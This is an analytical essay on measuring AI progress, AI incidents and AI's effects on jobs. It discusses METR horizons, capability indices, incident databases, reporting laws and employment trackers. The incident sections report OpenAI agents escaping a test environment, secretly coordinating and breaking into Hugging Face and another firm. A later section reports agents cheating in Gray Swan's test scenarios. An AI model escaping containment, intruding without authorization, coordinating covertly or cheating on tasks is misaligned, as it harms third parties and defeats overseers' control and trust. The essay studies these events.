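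Some of METR's evidence no longer comes from the horizon. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, published eleven days before the update, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks that software can check. It based this judgment mainly on one task, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. Such evidence can't be used to plot a trend, though it may be the best way to assess a model at the frontier.

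### What outside analysts found

METR's public data and code have let others test the series. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used version 1.1's results for 26 models on all 228 tasks. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this curve with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that can bend to fit the data.

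For AI models, task difficulty is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes of human time, so a 25-minute task in the suite is only a little harder than a three-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, roughly as METR assumed. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both tenfold gains cover the same distance on METR's chart.

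To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models on some families of tasks and predicted the results on the others. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all twelve measures they tried. The largest improvements were for AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models in the data, all the methods gave nearly the same curve.

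Nguyen and Fithian's method estimates each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use minutes or hours, yet after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The chart is evidently a good measure of models' ability on these tasks, but less reliable as a guide to what a given number of minutes means. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches. If so, a working-week horizon in a new suite could be a much larger or smaller step beyond a 16-hour horizon than it sounds, and a check that assumes a straight line would miss this.

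*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, examines the human completion times behind METR's estimates. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, even if only one or two people finished and others gave up. Allowing for uncertainty in that average widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent, and counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

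The trend holds up because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate. Only errors that grow with task length distort the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, recent models' horizons would be too low, and METR would have understated the pace of progress.

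After these checks, the choice of tasks remains the main weakness in the trend. Changing how the human times are treated moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, whereas changing the task suite in January shortened it by about 20 percent. METR also considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty in individual horizons than any choice in the analysis.

### Long horizons and ordinary work

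A sharper criticism is that none of this applies to real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons he attributed to the companies' models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply.

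METR had not measured the horizons in this comparison. Naam estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and converting between two trackers adds uncertainty. The two sides may also time tasks differently. If the companies used the time their own staff would need, the gap between newcomers and maintainers that Kwa and colleagues found, a factor of 5 to 18, would explain much of the ratio and leave a factor of about two to eight. That remainder fits Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that models do worse on messier tasks, and staff presumably also hand AI some problems that nobody could solve as stated.

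Naam has good evidence that a horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job one can hand over at work, and METR gives the same warning on its own page. His evidence that capability is growing more slowly than METR reports is weaker, because it covers only four months of one company's internal data, and the company can change which tasks its staff delegate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids timing people altogether. To work out how hard each of its 41 benchmarks is, it uses item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and

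expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. METR's curve has the same shape but uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Epoch has no outside measure of difficulty, so it must estimate capabilities and difficulties together from the scores.

A small example shows how far a new benchmark can move old scores. With a slope of 1, the logarithm of the odds of a score is C − D. Suppose an old model scores 20 percent on one benchmark and a middle model scores 80 percent. The logarithms are −1.39 and 1.39, so the two models are about 2.8 points apart. On a harder benchmark, the middle model scores 20 percent and a new model scores 80 percent, so they are also about 2.8 points apart. The index can therefore place the old and new models about 5.5 points apart, even though they never took the same test.

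Suppose Epoch then adds a third benchmark, on which the old model scores 40 percent and the middle one 60. Those scores imply a gap of only 0.8. If the two benchmarks these models share count equally, the best estimate of their gap is the average, 1.8, and the distance from the old model to the new one falls from 5.5 to 4.6. One benchmark would move the real index less, because its models have far more benchmarks in common.

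In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported a record 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable a few days later. The scale's zero and the size of a point are set by convention, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is about four months of progress.

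Epoch's index provides a long series, but its scores lack the plain meaning of hours and minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A steadily rising score can show that models are improving without showing how close they are to doing a particular job.

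A change of method is also easy to overlook because the index is always one continuous line. When the best score rises by five points, part of the rise may come from a new model and part from new estimates of the old benchmarks. A dated copy of the scores at each update would let readers separate the two.

### Numbered versions

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and compares their price and speed, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on about ten tests. When the tests become too easy, the company replaces some of them and gives the index a new version number. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered and added harder ones. The top score fell from about 73 to about 50, although no model had got worse. Version 5 followed in October 2026.

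An average is easier to check than a fitted scale, because anyone with the individual scores and the weights can recalculate it. Within one version, an old model's score stays the same when a new model comes out. The version number also marks where the series breaks, unlike a single continuous line. The drawback is that the series starts again with each new version. A model has a score in the new version only if someone runs it on the new tests, so a line from 2023 to 2026 would require either splicing versions together or running old models that companies still make available.

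The size of a gain on such an index also depends on which tests it includes. A ten-point gain may come from nearly saturated tests, where the last few questions are often ambiguous or wrongly marked, or from new tests on which models are improving quickly. Two versions of the index can therefore show different rates of AI progress even if they rank every model in the same order.

### Freezing the test or renewing it

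If METR had frozen its suite in March 2025, all its figures would be comparable, but the series would have ended in spring 2026 with several models it could not distinguish. A frozen test is still useful for models below its ceiling, including the cheap and freely downloadable ones that trail the leaders by some months. Renewing the test makes it possible to keep measuring the best models, but its developers then choose tasks knowing how current models perform, and that choice has affected METR's trend more than any other change METR has made.

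For a public tracker, renewing the test suite is the better choice, provided the makers score some of the same models on both the old and new suites. METR did this for 14 models in January. It also ran some models under both its old and new software, to separate the software's effect from that of the tasks. On the new tasks, it tried three models, and each one's horizon differed by three minutes or less between the two versions of the software. On the old tasks, it tried five models, and some differences were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164 under the new software, and o3 went from 94 to 78. Only o3 and GPT-4o had a statistically significant difference in their scores, so the other changes may be due to chance.

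METR's old estimates, code and dated log give readers a way to measure each change in turn.

| Change | What a reader can compare | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks and software together, January 2026 | Old and new horizons of the same models | From −57% to +55% |
| New testing software alone, January 2026 | The same tasks run under both systems | From −35% to +34% on the old tasks, up to three minutes on the new ones |
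| Fitting mistake, March 2026 | The published code with and without the penalty | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Notice about readings above 16 hours, May 2026 | The dated entry in the log | None on the figures |

The row that got the most attention as an error had a smaller effect than the routine expansion of the suite, so a log that listed only corrections would have omitted the larger change.

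To do the same for the November suite, readers need models with scores on both it and version 1.1, preferably several with horizons between one hour and 16, where the old suite was still reliable. METR could find such models harder to get with each new suite because companies withdraw old ones. It had to run one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks under the old software because they were about to be withdrawn. METR could prepare by running every departing model on the tasks it is developing for the next suite, even if it holds the results until that suite is ready.

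METR could also write down in advance what kinds of task a suite should contain, and in what proportions at each task length. It said in January that replacing tasks had shown how important it is to define this mix. For example, METR could require that a fifth of the tasks at every length be ones software cannot score. It could then replace any task that became too easy or leaked to the public with another of the same kind. Researchers who disagreed about the proportions could reweight the published results and compare their trend with METR's.

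## Counting AI incidents

METR knows how many times each model attempted each task, so it can calculate how often the model failed. People who count the harm AI does outside the laboratory have only reported cases. They don't know how many cases went unreported, or how often people used AI without trouble. Two of the best-known public counts differ by a factor of more than ten.

### Three counts and their definitions

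The AI Incident Database records events in which an AI system helped to cause harm, or nearly did. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the outcome. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The editors normally leave out forecasts, errors that never got beyond testing, and service outages. Anyone can submit a news article or a court filing, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event.

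The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that is almost entirely automatic. Its software takes about 1,000 clusters of AI news stories a day from a news service, and OpenAI's language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The software labels each article separately and gives the event the most common label, so an event that caused harm is recorded as a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger.

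Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a third tracker, which uses the AI Incident Database's reports rather than collecting its own. A language model classifies the reports by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Alleged harm and near harm | Harm, and events that could plausibly lead to it | The AI Incident Database's incidents |
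| Who collects | The public submits reports and editors decide | Software, from news sites | Nobody separately |
| Duplicates | Editors add later reports to the first record | A language model compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Past entries | Editors revise, merge and sometimes remove them | Software is relabelling entries from before November 2024 | The team plans to reclassify all of them |
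| Latest totals | 346 in 2025 | About 330 a month in 2025; about 18,579 in all by late October 2026 | 1,600 in all by November 2026 |

TechRound (2026) reported the figure of 346 from a review by the news site Cybernews. The OECD's monthly average comes from Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By these figures, the OECD's software added about as many entries in a month as the AI Incident Database's editors did in a year.

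Much of the gap comes from the definitions. In October 2026 the OECD monitor listed a warning from OECD and International Monetary Fund officials that AI may widen inequality between countries. The AI Incident Database's editors would treat that as a forecast. In November the monitor labelled a large service outage an AI incident, although its explanation included the company's denial that AI had caused the failure. The outage had serious consequences, so it might have met the editors' test for harm, but it would have failed their test for cause unless someone showed the company was wrong.

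The OECD's totals are also hard to compare with one another. Its methodology page gives an average of ten entries a day in one place and 30 in another. A copy of its list whose newest entry is from 14 September 2026 shows about 17,629 incidents and hazards, but one whose newest entry is from 16 September shows about 17,048. The OECD might have merged duplicates or relabelled old entries, or the copies might reflect different search settings. Growth to late October works out to 25 entries a day from the first copy and 43 from the second. A dated archive of the list, with a log of removals, would settle which rate is right.

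The AI Incident Database's editors document their changes better. Readers can download the complete database, and each record has a public history. The second version of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, lists new and clarified rules. One rule allows editors to create a record for a campaign, such as a series of election deepfakes, and a separate record for a single event within it. If editors do this more often than before, the count will rise even if the number of events doesn't. The guide includes no estimate of this effect.

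Counts by severity depend even more on judgement. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts independently rated ten incidents for each of ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual joint ratings at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the standard is low. The team also developed its improved instructions on the same ten incidents, and plans to test them on others before relying on them. Reclassifying the whole database with a new model will break every severity series, so the team should keep the old ratings available.

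### One break-in in three databases

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database covers the event in one record, *Incident 1604* (2026), dated 11 July, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account. The record has 12 reports attached, including both companies' disclosures and a reconstruction by outside researchers. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs, the editor added the news to the same record. The record includes later developments as dated notes.

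The OECD monitor has at least 12 entries involving the break-in, dated from 20 July to 6 September. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), describes an attack by an unnamed agent. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names OpenAI. On 28 July the monitor added two more entries, one about Hugging Face and four other platforms, the other about Hugging Face and the Modal Labs customer.

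The entries give conflicting accounts. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July. An entry from late August, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), attributes a break-in at Hugging Face to trials of a new mode for OpenAI's programming tool. The software also classified the harm inconsistently, putting the 21 July entry under disruption of critical infrastructure and the 20 and 25 July entries under harm to property.

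A few of the 12 entries contain something new. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers a separate takeover of a programming site, and an entry from 23 August combines the break-in with cases involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. Those separate events should probably have their own records. But the 19 August entry covers OpenAI's decision to pause development, which the AI Incident Database's editors would class as a response.

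The OECD warns of this problem in its methodology. The software collects articles about an event for four days, and an article that appears later is likely to be counted as a separate event. The second check, in which a language model compares summaries, evidently did not catch these cases. The OECD's total therefore depends partly on how long journalists keep writing about a story.

MIT's tracker should eventually include the break-in, since it takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. In November the tracker covered about 1,600 incidents, while the newest record on the database's home page was number 1828. The break-in is number 1604, which is close to the limit of what the MIT team had processed.

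### Cases and cases found

Epidemiologists distinguish between the number of people who have a disease and the number whom doctors find. The second depends on the first and on how hard anyone looks:

cases found = all cases × share found

Suppose AI seriously harms people in 1,000 incidents one year and 900 the next. If reporters and editors find 20 percent of the first year's incidents and 40 percent of the second's, the published count rises from 200 to 360, an 80 percent increase, although the actual number of incidents fell by 10 percent.

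The AI Incident Database's editors created 101 records between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Daniel Atherton, the editor, had noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. He classed 25 of the 148 as political influence operations, including 14 of the Kosovo records. Without his search, the database might have shown about half as many such operations that quarter.

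He warns readers not to treat clusters like this as measures of how often harm occurs. A similar search in Moldova or Nepal might have found as many incidents. The Kosovo search was still worth doing, because the incidents it found had received little or no attention elsewhere.

New records also often concern old events. Of the first 122 in the May–July batch, 47 are dated before 2026, including 37 from 2025 and one from 2020. If Cybernews counted the 346 incidents for 2025 by the date of the event, those 37 records would raise that year's total by about a tenth. Epidemiologists see the same kind of backfill, but here it can arrive years late. The latest year's total will therefore look too low when it is first published. Counting by the date an editor created the record avoids this but mixes events from several years.

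Some harms are also easier to notice than others. Deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents in 2025. The victim of a faked video and the celebrity in it usually find out about it, but someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. Atherton and McGregor add that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and stories in English.

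Shares of the total can also mislead, because a category's share can fall while its count rises. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Better models might explain this, but so might faster growth in other kinds of incident. For example, if technical failures rose from 50 to 80 a year while deepfake cases rose from 20 to 180, technical failures would fall from 71 to 31 percent of the combined total.

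Measuring whether AI is getting safer would mean dividing harm by use, but there is no agreed measure of use. Counting users gives the same weight to a person who asks a chatbot for recipes and a company that runs a thousand agents overnight. A count of requests would weight a joke and a medical question equally, and AI companies rarely publish one. The OECD divides incidents by the number of AI news events and finds that the share has fallen. But that share depends on what journalists cover, so it would also fall if they wrote twice as many stories about data centres and share prices, even if AI were no safer.

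### Estimating what every list missed

Epidemiologists can sometimes compare two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from both. They borrowed this method, capture–recapture, from biologists, who mark and release some fish, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 200 AI incidents, another has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4, or

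200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so by this estimate both lists missed 210. With samples of this size, chance alone would give a 95 percent range of roughly 420 to 580 for the total.

The calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is almost certainly false, because people who compile AI incident lists mostly read the same newspapers. Both lists will include famous incidents and miss obscure ones.

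To see the effect, suppose there are really 1,000 incidents, of which the press covered 100 heavily and the other 900 hardly at all.

| | All incidents | On the first list | On the second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily covered | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Hardly covered | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Within each group the lists are independent. The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 500, half the true number. Because the lists rely on the press, their overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If the lists do miss the same incidents, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

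Duplicate entries can make the estimate too high. If 30 of the second list's 150 entries were repeats of incidents that aren't on the first list, the second list would have only 120 distinct incidents, and the estimate would fall from 500 to 400. Anyone comparing the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database would first have to merge the OECD's 12 entries on the Hugging Face break-in. MIT's tracker would be useless as a second list because it is a copy of the AI Incident Database, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed incidents.

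A better second list would come from people who learn of incidents differently, such as insurers, hospitals or courts. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. If it marked where each entry came from, researchers could compare the sources. With three or more lists, they could also estimate how far some of the lists depend on one another.

### What a legal duty to report would change

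Laws in Europe and California now require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. These reports could produce a list that doesn't depend on journalists, with a definition written into law and a deadline for each report.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to control power networks, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's definition of an incident, but harm to health or property must be serious, so an incident that the OECD counts may fall below the Act's threshold.

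Under the law as passed in 2024, this duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 would apply to very little in the meantime. Separately, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Under the code of practice that OpenAI and others have signed, the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model is due within five days.

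California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a small number of companies have done. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

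- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
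- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could fit only the last kind of incident. The agents had coordinated in secret, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), and they were taking a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could still dispute whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's official count might therefore omit one of the most widely reported AI incidents of 2026.

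Legal counts will also be much smaller than the existing ones. About half the AI Incident Database's recent cases involve deepfakes, mostly made by scammers and anonymous accounts, who will not file reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the total rises from two to four, commentators could say that critical incidents have doubled, even though the increase could easily be chance.

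A duty to report starts only when a company notices an incident. OpenAI took days to detect the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer with poor monitoring could honestly report less than a careful one. American data on car crashes have the same problem. Since 2021 carmakers have had to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. They reported 392 in the first ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain. The regulator warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of cars or the miles they drove.

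### Tests with a known denominator

Researchers know the denominator in a test because they choose how many times to run it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Every model was tested on the same scenarios, so these rates can be compared in a way that incident counts cannot. A company with ten times as many customers as its rival will probably appear in more news stories, but the extra customers won't affect its test score.

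Models with the same average can behave differently. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 percent, as does a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that kind of task, but would have to check everything the second model did.

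The rates also don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and nobody knows how common such situations are at work. Suppose people use a cheap model with a 62.8 percent cheating rate for short tasks. If one task in a thousand gives it a chance to cheat, it will cheat on about 0.06 percent of them. If they use a model with a 0.8 percent rate for long projects, and one project in ten gives it a chance to cheat, it will cheat on 0.08 percent. The model with the far lower rate would cheat slightly more often per task, probably with worse consequences. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and companies can train their models on similar scenarios once they know which ones Gray Swan uses.

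To connect the two kinds of evidence, companies could have reviewers look for cheating in a random sample of their agents' real sessions. Dividing the number of sessions with cheating by the number reviewed would give a rate that doesn't depend on a victim or journalist noticing. Only the companies have those records, and customers' privacy limits what they could share. If the companies reported the rate each quarter with a fixed definition of cheating, researchers could check whether the models that cheat most in Gray Swan's tests also cheat most in real use.

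## Job-market trackers that answer the same question differently

Unlike counts of AI incidents, trackers of AI's effect on jobs have a denominator, because surveys and payroll records show how many people are working. Yet these trackers seem to contradict each other. In the summer of 2026, a journalist could accurately report from Yale's tracker that AI had barely changed the job market. Another could accurately report from Stanford's that employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was about a fifth lower than if it had kept pace with young people's employment in other jobs.

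Four trackers with promised monthly updates cover most of the debate. All four sort jobs by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Revelio, a vendor, runs one, and university researchers run the other three.

| Tracker | Data | What it counts | Compared with | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | Monthly household survey | Share of workers in each occupation | The years after computers and the internet arrived | Mostly stable (early 2026) |
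| Stanford and ADP | Payroll records of a fixed set of firms | Employees by age and occupation | November 2022 | Young workers' employment falling in exposed jobs (October 2026) |
| California | Unemployment insurance claims | New claims by occupation | 2019 and early 2020 | Within its recent range (September 2026) |
| Revelio (vendor) | Online career profiles and job advertisements | Advertisements, skills, AI adoption | Least exposed occupations | 29 percent gap in advertisements (September 2026) |

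### The mix of occupations

Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, uses the government's monthly household survey. Its researchers reason that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, the mix of occupations would change faster than usual. They measure the change with a dissimilarity index, Datamation (2025) reported. The standard formula is

index = ½ × Σ |share of workers now − share at the start|

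with the sum taken over all occupations. Suppose 30 percent of workers were in offices, 50 percent in services and 20 percent in trades when a technology arrived, and the shares are now 28, 51 and 21. The differences add up to 4, so the index is 2. At least 2 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

In autumn 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* compared the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. It found that the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

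The next readings were similar. In February 2026 Rogelberg quoted the lab's view that the picture "largely reflects stability" in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. The length of unemployment among people from exposed jobs had not changed either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says Yale's 2026 work found little relationship between exposure and total employment. It adds that Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale lab, and two colleagues got the same result after allowing for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations.

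If AI eliminated one job in ten in every occupation, the index would be zero because the mix of occupations would stay the same, though the unemployment rate would rise. Survey error raises the index on average because the formula counts every difference as positive. A shrinking sample can therefore make the job market appear to change faster.

Small groups barely register. In Stanford's payroll sample, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment when ChatGPT appeared. About 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and employment there later fell by about 11 percent:

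0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.005

If all those jobs had reappeared in less exposed occupations, Yale's index would have risen by about half a point over three and a half years. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method might miss a small disruption but would detect a large one.

### Young workers in a fixed set of firms

Stanford's tracker was designed to find small fires. It covers firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the previous five years. At launch there were 25,000 of them, with 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in November 2022. The lab ranks the occupations by exposure, divides them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations, and follows employment in each by age. From November 2022 to April 2026, the yearly growth rates were:

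| | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over those 41 months, young workers' employment fell by about 12 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 7 percent in the least exposed, a relative decline of about 18 percent for the most exposed (0.876 ÷ 1.070 ≈ 0.82). Among workers of all ages, employment grew in every exposure group.

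Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, as updated on 21 October 2026, also gives separate results for men and women. Since ChatGPT's launch, young women's employment has fallen by 4.5 percent a year in the most exposed jobs and risen by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed, so the gap has widened by an average of 5.8 points a year. In the past year, their employment fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed jobs and 3.6 percent in the least exposed, so the gap widened by 1.8 points. For young men, the gap widened by 4.2 points in the past year, compared with an average of 5.2 points a year since the launch. The women's figures may be partly noise, because the least exposed fifth of occupations contains only 6.4 percent of the sample's workers.

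Every month the lab moves its five-year window forward, which changes the set of firms and can change past figures. The June and October dashboards therefore cover slightly different firms. The lab also plans to enlarge and reweight the sample, which will create a break in the series.

### Layoffs and missing hires

An employer can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 100 young analysts, 30 of whom leave each year for other jobs or promotions, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20, it has 90 analysts a year later without layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found this pattern in the payroll data. Hiring of young people into AI-exposed jobs fell relative to hiring into other jobs, while the rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations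 as in the least.

California's tracker would mostly miss graduates who have never had a job, because they generally cannot claim unemployment insurance. California Policy Lab found no surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's launch and May 2026. These occupations' share of all claims was also not significantly higher than before the pandemic. In September, the three-month average of claims from exposed occupations was about 49,900 when exposure was measured by potential and 65,300 when it was measured by observed AI use.

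Claims did rise among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations, and rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology-related industries. They were still high in May 2026. Stanford's payroll data fit the regional pattern, since young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 21 percent in the West but only 7 percent in the South.

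Layoffs rose among California's graduates, while departures from exposed jobs fell in the payroll data. Both findings can be right, because departures include resignations, and people resign less when jobs are scarce. If a firm's resignations fall from 20 to 14 a year while its layoffs rise from 5 to 8, its total departures fall from 25 to 22. The two trackers also cover different places and ages.

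Revelio Labs uses job postings to measure demand for new staff. In its September edition, it put the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 29 percent, down from 40 percent in July. That is a large change in two months for a trend that economists expect to unfold over years, and several more months of data are needed before calling it a recovery. Postings are also an unreliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI can lead employers to post more vacancies that they have little intention of filling.

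Revelio's other figures cover changes that the university trackers do not follow. About 7.2 percent of workers list at least one AI skill, and the number of firms newly adopting AI each month was 17 percent lower than in July. Revelio also estimates that 90 percent of the yearly change in work activities happens within occupations. If that is roughly right, Yale's index misses most of the change in what people do at work, because a bookkeeper who now spends the day checking an AI system's entries still counts as a bookkeeper. Revelio uses the tracker to advertise its data, which gives it some incentive to report striking results, so a careful reader would look for the same result in a source without a commercial interest.

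### What makes a job exposed

Most of these researchers use ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2024. They broke occupations into tasks and had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. The version in Stanford's tracker is

exposure = share of tasks a model speeds up alone + ½ × share it speeds up with extra software

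If a job has ten equally important tasks, four of the first kind, four of the second and two that AI cannot help with, it scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

This measures what AI could do. Other researchers measure what people use AI for, often with records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The Yale researchers found little correlation between the two measures, partly because programmers used Claude so heavily. Switching from one measure to the other therefore moves many occupations into different groups.

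The choice of exposure measure does not seem to change the broad findings much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and each time young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, also ran its tests on five measures (EIG 2025). Its results were similar across all five, but it found no effect on total employment. The choice of measure therefore probably does not explain why the two studies disagree.

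Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the usage records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those in which they work on tasks with it. For workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in handing over whole tasks was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in employment. Working on tasks with Claude had no significant effect at that age. The pattern also appeared with later usage records, and it was steadily weaker at older ages. General explanations such as high interest rates do not predict this pattern, but jobs that people can hand over to AI may also be declining for other reasons.

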